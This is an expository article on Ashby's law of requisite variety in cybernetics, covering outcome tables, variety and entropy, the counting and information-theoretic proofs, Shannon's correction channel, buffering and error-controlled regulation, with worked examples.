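# The Law of Requisite Variety in Cybernetics and Control

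## What regulation and variety mean

The law of requisite variety is a theorem of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Under this law, the number of different responses a regulator has limits how steadily it can hold some quantity. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Control engineers have since worked out related limits on feedback, and management writers have used the law to design organizations. People also cite it in arguments about whether humans can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

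### A water bath

One of Ashby's simplest examples is a water bath that a thermostat should keep between 36 and 37 °C. Disturbances (D) are outside changes that would alter the temperature if the regulator did nothing, such as a cold flask lowered into the bath, a draught or a patch of sunlight. The regulator (R), which control theorists call the controller, chooses a response to each disturbance, and here it is the thermostat with its heater. The outcome (E) is the resulting temperature, and the acceptable set is the range from 36 to 37 °C.

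The case also needs a fixed rule that gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. This is the outcome table. Suppose that only three things ever happen to the bath and that the heater has three settings. With invented temperatures, the table might look like this:

| Disturbance | Heater off | Heater normal | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold flask | 34.5 °C | 35.5 °C | 36.5 °C |
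| Nothing | 35.5 °C | 36.5 °C | 37.5 °C |
| Sunlight | 36.5 °C | 37.5 °C | 38.5 °C |

The disturbance determines the row, the regulator then selects the column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator cannot change the entries, because the physics of water and heaters fixes them. With all three settings, it can reach 36.5 °C in every row. Without the high setting, the cold flask leaves the bath at 35.5 °C at best, which is too cold.

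Ashby also took the acceptable set as given throughout his book. He started from a goal, such as a cat keeping itself dry or a fish keeping itself wet, and asked only how a regulator could reach it. Outcomes and disturbances need not be single numbers like a temperature. An automatic pilot's outcome has three parts, the yaw, pitch and roll of the aircraft, and one "disturbance" for a railway signalman is a whole pattern of trains arriving at his section.

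Ashby concluded from the bath example that a good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbances to the outcome. If two baths are tested for a day against similar disturbances, the better one has the flat temperature record, and nobody could work out from that record when the flasks went in. To say how much information a regulator blocks, we need a way to measure it.

### Variety

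Ashby defines variety as the number of distinguishable elements in a set. The list c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve entries but a variety of three. In the water bath, the disturbances and the heater settings each have a variety of three. The table contains five different temperatures, and good regulation reduces the variety of those that occur to one.

Variety is the number of distinguishable states, so it depends on the observer. Ashby gives the example of a semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions. Close up, an observer can distinguish 8 × 8 = 64 signals. From far away, the observer cannot tell which arm is which, so "left up, right down" looks the same as "left down, right up", and only 36 signals remain. Any figure for the variety of a real system therefore depends on a prior decision about which differences matter.

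Variety can also be measured in bits, using a logarithm. A set of N elements has a variety of log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. Eight states have a variety of 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of them. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits, and a set with only one element has zero.

Logarithms are useful for measuring variety because they turn multiplication into addition. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but cannot sex them, while his wife can sex them but knows nothing about breeds. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1 bit, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen classes.

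The varieties of the parts, measured in bits, can be added only when the parts vary independently. British traffic lights have three lamps, which would give eight combinations, or 3 bits, if they varied independently. The lights actually show four combinations, or 2 bits. Ashby calls this kind of shortfall constraint, and successful regulation involves a lot of it. In the water bath, nine pairs of disturbance and heater setting are possible, but a thermostat that works uses only three.

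### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

A plain count gives a flask that goes in once a year the same weight as sunlight that falls on the bath every afternoon. Entropy, the measure that the American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, takes the frequencies into account. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define it in half a line as a probabilistic measure of variety. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

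H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about X before anyone observes it. When X has N equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ N bits, so eight equally likely states again have 3 bits. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy.

Applying the same formula to pairs of values gives the joint entropy of two variables, H(X,Y). The conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

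Ashby worked through Shannon's four-case example of a line that carries 0s and 1s and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. If we apply this example to the bath, X is the disturbance (cold or warm) and Y is the signal about it that reaches the regulator.

| Disturbance X | Signal Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 0.495 |
| Cold | Warm | 0.005 |
| Warm | Cold | 0.005 |
| Warm | Warm | 0.495 |

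The two common cases contribute 1.0044 bits to the joint entropy and the two rare ones 0.0764 bits, so H(X,Y) is about 1.081 bits. Each signal occurs half the time, so H(Y) is exactly 1 bit. The uncertainty about the disturbance that remains after the signal arrives is therefore H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) = 0.081 bits. The disturbance started with 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information is 0.919 bits.

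With an error rate of one per cent, the regulator thus loses about eight per cent of the information. Ashby used the example of a cut line to show that the error rate is, in general, a poor measure of lost information. If the receiver tosses a coin for each symbol, half the symbols will still be correct, although nothing has been transmitted. The formulas correctly give zero mutual information in this case, because all four combinations of sent and received symbols have probability 0.25, which makes the joint entropy 2 bits and H(X|Y) 1 bit.

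### Open loops, closed loops and buffering

A heater on a timer is an example of open-loop control, which works without information about the current state of the system. The timer switches the heater on at six whether the water is cold or nearly boiling. A thermostat measures the water's temperature and acts on the reading, which is closed-loop control, also called feedback control.

Feedback has a weakness that Ashby thought fundamental. A thermostat receives information about the cold flask only through the water temperature, so the heater cannot respond until the water has begun to cool. If the regulator held the temperature perfectly constant, the temperature would carry no information about the disturbances, and the regulator would have nothing to act on. A regulator that works from error alone can therefore never be perfect. This hardly matters for a water bath, because the acceptable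 set is one degree wide and small swings within it supply the information. Similarly, a long shortage of oxygen in the tissues eventually raises the number of red blood cells, and the body is responding to the shortage rather than to the move to high altitude that caused it.

Some regulators do better by getting information about the disturbance itself, which engineers call feedforward. A mouse that runs for its hole when the cat approaches is responding to the threat before it is hurt. Ashby's basic scheme assumes this order, with the regulator choosing its column already knowing the row. Regulation can still fail because the regulator lacks information, like a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, or because it has the information but lacks the responses, like a helmsman with a stuck rudder.

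Many disturbances need no response. A small cold flask barely changes the temperature of a large bath, whatever the heater does. This is buffering, in which the system itself absorbs disturbances without any choice by the regulator. Ashby's examples from nature include the tortoise's shell and the seal's blubber, which he contrasted with a fencer who wears no armour and relies on watching his opponent and parrying. In an outcome table, buffering appears as the same outcome occurring more than once in a column. In one of Ashby's tables, five disturbances met with the same response lead to only three outcomes.

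### Ashby and the problem of survival

Ashby (1903–1972) studied medicine at Cambridge and at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. He worked as a psychiatrist and pathologist before becoming director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, in 1947. His main question was how living things, and above all the brain, adapt. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after disturbances at its input.

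Ashby reached the law by first asking what it means for an animal to survive. A mouse chased by a cat can pass through many postures and temperatures and still be a living mouse, but not once it is in four pieces. For Ashby, survival means that a few essential variables, such as the temperature or the volume of the blood, stay within physiological limits. The American physiologist Walter Cannon had already described how the body regulates its interior. Ashby held that outward behaviour such as hunting or earning a living is regulation too, because a skilled hunter gets through hard times without his liver and tissues reaching a dangerous state. On this account, natural selection favours genes that put a good regulator between the world's disturbances and the essential variables. Ashby then asked how good such a regulator could possibly be.

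He also had a medical motive. In the preface to the 1956 book, he gave its purpose as finding the principles to follow when trying to "restore normal function to a sick organism", meaning a human patient.

Chapter 11 of that book is devoted to the law. Ashby returned to the law in a 1958 paper in the journal *Cybernetica*, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, which most readers now find in a 1991 reprint. He extended the argument to groups of people. One person can process only a limited amount of information, and a team can process much more, but only if it is organized efficiently.

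### The law and the slogan

The law is that a regulator can keep outcomes within the acceptable set only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances that remain after buffering. Ashby's short version was that only "variety can destroy variety". He proved it first by counting entries in a table and then with entropies. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

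The law compares the regulator's responses with the disturbances that matter to the outcome, regardless of how complex the regulated system is inside. People often quote a looser version, that a controller must be as complex as the thing it controls. A popular form is "Only complexity absorbs complexity", which Ashby seems never to have written. A glossary entry, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, comes close to this version when it requires at least as much variety in the regulator as in "the system being regulated". The water bath is a counterexample, because a heater with three settings controls the temperature well even though the water's molecules can be in an astronomical number of states.

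Regulation can succeed even when there are more disturbances than responses. Ashby set his readers a puzzle about a butler who is expecting one guest but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please whoever comes with just the gin and the sherry, because sherry suits both men. The whisky adds to his variety, but none of the guests drink it. If the cellar held whisky, rum and beer, he would have the same variety but could please nobody, so enough variety is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

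Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn make a similar correction in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a longer article on the same site, Principia Cybernetica Web. They accept that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances if it must block every disturbance completely by its own action. But they reject this as a general statement because it leaves out buffering. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions. It looks for food and avoids poisons by speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

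The bacterium is a less tidy case than they suggest. It chooses between two actions over and over, and ten choices in a row already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, so its variety over a minute is much larger than two. But the example shows that applying the law requires knowing what the disturbances are, which of them need different responses, and how long the regulator has to respond, rather than just counting the buttons on a controller.

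## Ashby's counting theorem and its proof

To prove the law, Ashby described a game between two players, D and R. The game uses a table like the one for the water bath, with letters in place of temperatures. D chooses a row, and then R, knowing D's choice, chooses a column. R wins if the outcome is the target letter, say *a*.

This is the first table:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
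| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can get an *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. He could get a *b* or a *c* every time just as easily, so he has complete control of the outcome. The second table is less kind to him:

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ | Can R get a *b*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a | Yes |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | No |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | No |
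| 4 | d | b | a | b | Yes |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | Yes |

Every row contains an *a* and a *d*, so R can always get either. He cannot always get a *b*, because rows 2 and 3 have none, and he can never get a *c*. R has more moves here than in the first table but less control.

### The no-repeat condition

Ashby thought that little could be said in general about R's prospects if every kind of table was allowed. He therefore considered only tables in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column, which excludes games that are too easy. In the second table, for example, column γ has an *a* in each of its first four rows. If D never played 5, R could play γ every time without looking at D's move.

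Under this condition, if R sticks to one column, every move that D makes gives a different outcome. To keep the outcome the same when D changes rows, R has to change columns. The condition does not restrict how the columns are related to each other, so the same letter may appear in several columns, and R can hold an outcome steady only if it does.

Whether a real table meets the condition depends on how finely the observer distinguishes outcomes. The water-bath table meets it because the three temperatures in each column differ. If the observer recorded only "acceptable" and "too hot or too cold", the three disturbances would share two outcomes, and every column would contain a repeat. The theorem therefore has to be applied to the finer list of outcomes, and the acceptable set is considered only afterwards.

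### The proof

Ashby's third table has nine rows and three columns of letters, with no repeats in any column. The last column below is an addition and gives one possible strategy for R:

| D's move | α | β | γ | One strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ gives k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α gives k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β gives k |
| 4 | b | b | b | α gives b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α gives c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α gives h |
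| 7 | j | d | d | α gives j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ gives j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ gives h |

A strategy gives R exactly one reply to each of D's moves, so R marks one letter in each row. If D eventually plays every move, the marked letters are the outcomes that occur. The theorem is that with r rows and c columns, R must mark at least r/c different letters, here at least 9/3 = 3.

Ashby considers R's choices row by row. Suppose R marks the *k* in row 1, which is in column γ. To get another *k* in row 2, he must leave column γ, because it has no second *k*. He finds one in column α, and a third in column β in row 3. He has now used the *k* in every column, so he must get a new letter in row 4.

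The same reasoning works for any table and any order of rows:

1. Each outcome occurs at most once in a column, by the no-repeat condition.
2. There are c columns, so each outcome occurs at most c times in the whole table. R can therefore use it in at most c rows.
3. If R's strategy produces m different outcomes, they cover at most m × c rows.
4. The strategy has to cover all r rows, so m × c ≥ r, and therefore m ≥ r/c.

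The number of outcomes is a whole number, so a fractional bound rounds up. For example, without its high setting, the water bath has three disturbances and two responses. The bound is 3/2, so at least two temperatures must occur. At best, the thermostat keeps the bath at 35.5 °C when the cold flask goes in and at 36.5 °C otherwise, which gives exactly two temperatures.

If R has only one move, the outcomes are as varied as D's moves, and D has full control. With two moves, R can at best halve the number of outcomes, and with three, cut it to a third.

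### The law in bits

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, all measured in bits, then

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Ashby named this form the law of requisite variety. In the nine-row table, V(D) is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and V(R) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The outcome must therefore retain at least 1.58 bits of variety, which again means at least three distinct outcomes. Once a regulator has reached the minimum, it can remove another bit of variety from the outcome only if it gains another bit of variety in its responses.

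Suppose g of the outcomes are acceptable. Each occurs at most once in a column, so the table has at most g × c acceptable entries. Each of the r rows needs at least one of them, so the number of responses, c, must be at least r/g. For example, a regulator that faces 64 disturbances and has four acceptable outcomes needs at least 16 responses, or 6 − 2 = 4 bits.

Ashby's simplest example has only one acceptable outcome. A press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in lighting and distance. To make all the negatives equally dense and equally sharp, the photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

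### Why enough responses can still fail

The theorem gives a minimum, and many tables do not allow R to reach it. Suppose the water bath's heater jams at its normal setting, and the thermostat can still switch only an indicator lamp:

| Disturbance | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Cold flask | 35.5 °C | 35.5 °C |
| Sunlight | 37.5 °C | 37.5 °C |

There are two disturbances and two responses, and no column contains a repeat, so the bound is 2/2 = 1. This would allow a perfectly steady temperature, but both temperatures occur whatever the thermostat does, because the lamp does not heat the water. The number of responses used in the bound includes those that have no effect on the temperature.

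The nine-row table also does not attain its lower bound of three outcomes, though this is harder to see. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so each needs its own outcome, and R cannot reduce the number below five. The strategy in the table's last column gives exactly five (*k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*). Ashby correctly claimed only that the number could not be below three. His proof assumed the most favourable case for R, and this table is not such a case.

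A regulator that reaches the minimum variety may still hold the outcome at the wrong value. One of Ashby's exercises is about a car whose back wheels are skidding. The tail moves left or right, and the driver can turn the wheel left or right. The car straightens if the driver always turns the wheel the way the tail is moving, and the skid gets worse if the driver always turns it the other way. If the only two outcomes are "straightens" and "gets worse", both strategies reduce the variety of outcomes to one.

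### When outcomes repeat

Buffering puts repeats into the columns, and then the no-repeat condition fails. Ashby extended the theorem to tables in which each outcome occurs k times in every column. The proof needs only one change. Each outcome now occurs k × c times in the table, so R can use it in at most k × c rows, and the number of outcomes is at least r/(k × c). In bits,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R).

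For example, suppose that each of the three disturbances to the water bath comes in two forms that affect the temperature equally, such as a cold flask of milk and a cold flask of water. The table now has six rows, but every temperature in a column occurs twice. The bound is 6/(2 × 3) = 1, so three heater settings can still be enough for twice as many disturbances.

The term log₂ k is thus the contribution of buffering. Principia Cybernetica Web writes it as a constant K, so that V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. Real outcomes seldom repeat equally often. The bound still holds if k is the largest number of times that any outcome occurs in any column, but it may then be very weak. In the table with five rows and four columns, *a* occurs four times in column γ, so k is 4 and the bound is 5/16, which rules nothing out because every table has at least one outcome.

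The online text of Ashby's book misprints the last term of this formula as "log VR", although VR, his symbol for V(R), is already a logarithm. The 1956 printing has VR alone, as the proof requires. With 64 disturbances, 16 responses and k = 2, the correct bound is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. The misprinted formula gives 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 bits, or eight outcomes, which makes the regulator look much weaker than it is. The online text also drops "only" from "only variety can destroy variety", and without that word the sentence no longer states the theorem.

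Other complications add rows to the table. If the mains voltage fluctuates, the heater's high setting does not always have the same effect, so the table no longer gives definite outcomes. Ashby therefore counted the voltage as part of the disturbance. Three disturbances at two voltages make six rows, each with definite outcomes. He treated the system's starting state the same way when it cannot be standardized. He warned that thinking differently about the noise does not remove it. The regulator now faces a longer table and needs a more complex strategy.

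### The general and his signallers

So far R has known D's move exactly. A real regulator learns about disturbances through some channel, such as a nerve or a telephone line. If only two different messages ever reach the regulator, it will make the same response to every disturbance that produces the same message, so it can use at most two responses even if a hundred are available. Ashby concluded that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

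He set an exercise about a general who faces an enemy army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, so together they have 10 million bits a day. The general gets his intelligence from ten signallers. Each of them transmits 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter:

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day.

This is less than one-seventeenth of what he would need for complete regulation, and Ashby calls it "grossly insufficient". The general would need 174 signallers working at the same rate. Even with perfect intelligence, he could answer less than four per cent of the enemy's variety, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, a total of 360,000 bits.

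The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how Ashby set the problem. He assumes that every difference between two enemy manoeuvres matters, so each needs its own reply. In practice, many movements of a division do not affect the outcome of a battle, and these belong under buffering. He also assumes that every reply goes through the general. A company commander who sees the enemy cross a bridge and fires on them has responded to a disturbance without using the signallers or the general's dictation.

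Another exercise applies the law in reverse, using a regulator known to work to estimate the disturbances it faces. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, which is 0.63 bits a second. The wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, which is 5.64 bits a second. Experience shows that these controls are normally enough to keep a ship safe, so Ashby inferred that gusts, traffic and shoals do not usually provide more than the sum of the two rates, about 6.3 bits a second. This limit covers only disturbances that need a response, since the hull absorbs many small waves without any steering.

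In a third exercise, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each of which can carry 20 bits a second. It faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second, so the dangers have a variety of 10 bits a second. The nerve can carry 200 times as much, and Ashby's answer is that it is sufficient for the insect's defence. But the nerve's large capacity doesn't prove that the insect can defend itself, because it could see all ten dangers and still have no way to escape from one of them.

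### Letting someone else choose the outcome

In the first table, R could force *a*, *b* or *c* as he liked. Ashby used this to connect regulation with control. Suppose that a separate controller, C, decides which letter is to be the target, and R has to obey. (This is not the controller of control engineering, which is R itself.) R now needs to know both C's order and D's move, and he plays as follows:

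| C's order | Reply to 1 | Reply to 2 | Reply to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | β | α | γ |
| b | α | γ | β |
| c | γ | β | α |

If C orders the sequence *a, b, a, c, c, a*, that sequence will appear whatever D does. Perfect regulation by R thus lets C control the outcome completely, without needing to know what the disturbances are.

R still needs only three moves for the nine combinations of order and disturbance, because each move serves in three of them. For instance, β produces *a* against 1, *c* against 2 and *b* against 3. R must, however, receive more information. In one of Ashby's exercises, C has to send 20 bits a second to the outcome while D produces 5 bits of noise a second, of which the system would let through 2 if R did nothing. R then needs at least 20 bits a second from C and at least 2 about the disturbances.

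Imperfect regulation also limits C's control. In the nine-row table, *k* occurs only in the first three rows, so when C sets *k* as the target, R can achieve it against disturbances 1, 2 and 3 but not against the other six.

### How much could a dictator control?

Ashby admitted that the law is obvious in simple cases like the photographer's. He thought it became useful in very large systems, where intuition is a poor guide, and gave Hitler as an example. He argued that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said his control was total. Hitler's office did not increase the amount of information he could take in and give out as one man.

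The claim depends on all the regulation passing through the dictator himself, as it passes through the general in the exercise, which would make Hitler R. But a dictator can also be C, who sets targets and leaves officials, police and party members to deal with whatever gets in the way. They receive information and choose responses that he never learns about. The variety of their responses adds to his, and the outcomes may still be the ones he ordered.

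Ashby allowed for this in the last chapter of the book. He wrote that a regulator cannot magnify its own capacity directly under the law, but other sources can supplement it. He imagined twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. The task may be beyond them if they adjust the controls by hand, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and maintain air-conditioners, because each machine measures the air in its own room and responds automatically.

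So one man-power is a limit on what Hitler could personally select, and a much larger amount of regulation could have served his aims. Ashby left his statement for the future to test. As he had pointed out a few pages earlier, the theorem does not depend on experiment, so a test could only address the assumption about how much of the regulation in Germany really went through one man.

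## The law stated with entropy and Shannon's correction channel

The counting proof gives a rare disturbance the same weight as a common one, and it doesn't cover regulators that sometimes misread the disturbance. Ashby proved the law a second time with Shannon's entropies, to show that it wasn't limited to rectangular tables. The entropy proof covers disturbances that keep arriving, some more often than others, and regulators whose responses are partly random.

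### The derivation

D, R and E are now random variables, and the proof does not depend on which of them causes which. In place of the rule that no outcome occurs twice in a column, Ashby assumed that

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

Once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. In a table without repeats, the two uncertainties are equal because each disturbance has its own outcome in each column. The inequality also allows for systems that add their own noise.

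The law follows in four steps:

1. The joint entropy of D and R is the same whichever variable comes first: H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the assumption, H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R), so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The right-hand side is the joint entropy H(R,E), which never exceeds H(R) + H(E). Hence H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).
4. Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

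The last two terms are the mutual information with its sign reversed, so the law can also take the form

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

The right-hand side equals H(D|R), so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance is to someone who sees only the regulator's response.

The bound is lowest when H(R|D) is zero, meaning that the disturbance determines the response. The bound is then H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as the counting law.

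The online text of Ashby's book prints the last line with H_D(E) where the derivation gives H_D(R), written H(R|D) here. This misprint changes the result for the thermostat that could switch only an indicator lamp. Suppose its two disturbances are equally likely and it switches the lamp at random. H(D), H(R) and H(R|D) are then all 1 bit, so the correct formula gives a minimum outcome entropy of 1 bit, which matches the actual value. H(E|D) is zero because the lamp does not affect the temperature, so the misprinted formula gives a minimum of zero, which would mean that the bath could be perfectly steady.

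### Eight disturbances and four responses

Suppose eight equally likely disturbances would leave a bath 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 degrees too warm, and a cooler can remove 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The disturbances have 3 bits of entropy. With a perfect sensor, the cooler can remove nothing when the bath would be 0 or 1 degree too warm, 2 degrees when it would be 2 or 3 degrees too warm, and so on. It uses its four settings equally often, so H(R) is 2 bits, and H(R|D) is zero. The law requires the outcome to have at least 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 bit of entropy. The bath ends up on target half the time and one degree too warm the other half, so the outcome has exactly 1 bit.

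Now suppose the sensor is noisy. It sends two binary digits, enough to specify one of the four settings, over the line from Shannon's example, which flips one digit in a hundred and loses 0.081 bits per digit. The cooler still uses its settings equally often, so H(R) is still 2 bits. But H(R|D) is now 0.162 bits, so the bound rises to 3 + 0.162 − 2 = 1.162 bits.

The table gives the results for this sensor and for two worse ones, in bits:

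| Digits wrong | H(R\|D) | I(D;R) | Lower bound on H(E) | Actual H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.162 | 1.838 | 1.162 | 1.181 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.938 | 1.062 | 1.938 | 2.110 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.656 |

All four regulators have the same four responses and use them equally often, so counting responses cannot distinguish them. They differ only in how much their responses depend on the disturbances.

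The noisy regulators do slightly worse than the bound because their outcomes carry some information about the responses. For instance, if the bath is six degrees too cold, the cooler must have been at its strongest setting. In a table without repeats, the gap between the actual entropy and the bound is exactly I(E;R).

In the last row, each digit from the sensor is no more informative than a coin toss. The temperature then has more entropy than the disturbances had. Leaving the cooler at one setting would be better, since that would let through only the original 3 bits.

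### Shannon's correction channel

In 1958 Ashby recalled that he found the law in his work on biology and only later noticed its relation to Theorem 10 in Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

In Shannon's theorem, a sender transmits a message x over a noisy line, and the receiver gets y. An observer who can see both x and y notes the errors and sends correction data z to the receiver over a second line, the correction channel. Shannon used the term equivocation for H(x|y), the uncertainty about the message that remains after reception. He proved that a correction channel whose capacity equals the equivocation is enough to correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a channel with less capacity is not.

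The line in his example carries 1,000 digits a second, so its equivocation is 81 bits a second. Only about ten digits a second are wrong, but the receiver needs the 81 bits to identify which ones to flip back.

Shannon's argument that 81 bits a second are enough uses long messages. Over T seconds, about 2^(81T) original messages could reasonably have produced what the receiver got, and it takes 81T bits to single out the right one. To show that less is not enough, he started from the fact that x and z together are at least as uncertain as x alone:

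H(z|y) + H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y).

Since H(z|y) is at most H(z), it follows that

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z).

The left-hand side is the uncertainty that remains after correction. With a correction channel of 50 bits a second, it is at least 31 bits a second.

Ashby matched Shannon's noise with the disturbance and the correction channel with the regulator. The message in his version has zero entropy, because a regulator has to "transmit" a constant. With binary digits, this gives an outcome table:

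| What the noise did | Receiver leaves the digit | Receiver flips the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Wrong |
| Flipped the digit | Wrong | Right |

No outcome occurs twice in a column, so the law applies. The noise has an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit, and the receiver needs that much information about the noise to correct every wrong digit.

The law matches only the negative half of Shannon's Theorem 10, which says that a correction channel with too little capacity cannot correct all the errors. Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* therefore goes too far in calling the theorem an "isomorph" of the law, a view it attributes to Krippendorff. Under Theorem 10, enough capacity guarantees success, but a regulator with enough information and enough responses can still fail, as the thermostat with the lamp does. This is because a regulator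 cannot change its outcome table, whereas Shannon's receiver can always correct a wrong digit. Shannon also noted that coding close to the ideal generally requires a delay, because the coder has to collect a long stretch of message first, and some regulators, such as a cyclist hit by a gust, cannot wait that long.

### Buffering and the regulator's ignorance

When the system itself absorbs some of the disturbances, the outcome can be less uncertain than the disturbance even with the response fixed. Ashby allowed for this by weakening his assumption to H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, where K is the buffering in bits. The same four steps then give

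H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

If no outcome occurs more than k times in a column, K can be set to log₂ k. Suppose the water bath is large enough for disturbances 0 and 1 to have no effect, while 2 and 3 warm it by 2 degrees, 4 and 5 by 4 degrees, and 6 and 7 by 6 degrees. K is then 1 bit, and with a perfect sensor the bound is 3 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 0. The cooler's four settings can hold the temperature exactly on target.

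In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn credit the extended formula to Arvid Aulin, a Finnish systems theorist, and interpret H(R|D) as the regulator's ignorance. When it is zero, the disturbance completely determines the response, and when it equals H(R), the regulator acts blindly. More buffering, more responses, or more knowledge of which response to choose can therefore reduce the variety of the outcome. Adding responses without knowledge makes a blind choice less likely to succeed. If only one response is right, the chance of choosing it falls from one in four with four responses to one in 64 with 64.

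Heylighen and Joslyn write that this term was only implicit in Ashby's non-probabilistic version of the law. It is explicit in his entropy version, although he immediately considered the case where it is zero. Aulin seems to have added mainly the interpretation.

H(R|D) measures only how consistently the regulator responds to each disturbance, so "ignorance" is a loose name for it. Suppose an electrician wires the cooler backwards, so that it removes 6 degrees after the mildest disturbances and nothing after the strongest. H(R|D) is still zero, which would count as complete knowledge. But in the bath without buffering, the eight disturbances now lead to eight different temperatures, from 6 degrees too cold to 7 degrees too warm, so the regulator has removed no variety.

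For ordinary variables, H(R|D) cannot be negative. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out that the corresponding quantum quantity can be negative when the regulator and the disturbance are entangled. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such quantum correlations could help a regulator further reduce the variety of the outcome.

Aulin also applied these ideas to society. Joslyn (1993), in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, reports Aulin's conclusion that the weaker and more uncertain the available regulators are, the more hierarchy they need to achieve the same result. This does not follow directly from the inequality, which has no term for hierarchy. Aulin's own paper, *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1979), which he signed Aulin-Ahmavaara, started instead from a broader theory of how regulation can be amplified.

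### Regulators that see only the error

So far the regulator has had some information about the disturbance before it acted. In his twelfth chapter, Ashby considered a regulator whose response depends only on the outcome. He concluded that no such regulator can achieve anything in a table without repeats.

He called the proof easy and left it out. One version starts by supposing that two disturbances lead to the same outcome. The regulator cannot distinguish them, so it gives both the same response. But in a column without repeats, the same response gives them different outcomes, which contradicts the supposition. Every disturbance must therefore have its own outcome. The entropies give the same result. Because E determines R, H(E) equals H(E,R), and

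H(E,R) = H(R) + H(E|R) ≥ H(R) + H(D|R) = H(D,R) ≥ H(D).

Thermostats can work despite this argument, which treats the outcome that informs the response and the outcome that results from it as the same. A thermostat acts on one temperature reading and changes the next. If a disturbance lasts, the regulator can use the first error to correct later ones. In the bath with the cooler, a lasting disturbance first appears as an error of 0 to 7 degrees, with 3 bits of entropy. The cooler can then reduce the entropy of later readings to 1 bit.

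This method works only when the first error is tolerable. Ashby noted that a land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst. If it turns back towards water halfway, it is uncomfortable but survives.

The method also requires past disturbances to help predict future ones. If each disturbance to the bath lasted for only one reading and was then replaced by an unrelated one, the last error would carry no information about the next disturbance, and the outcome would keep at least 3 bits however well the thermostat was designed. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the input sequence. In the bath, the constraint is that a disturbance present now will probably still be there at the next reading.

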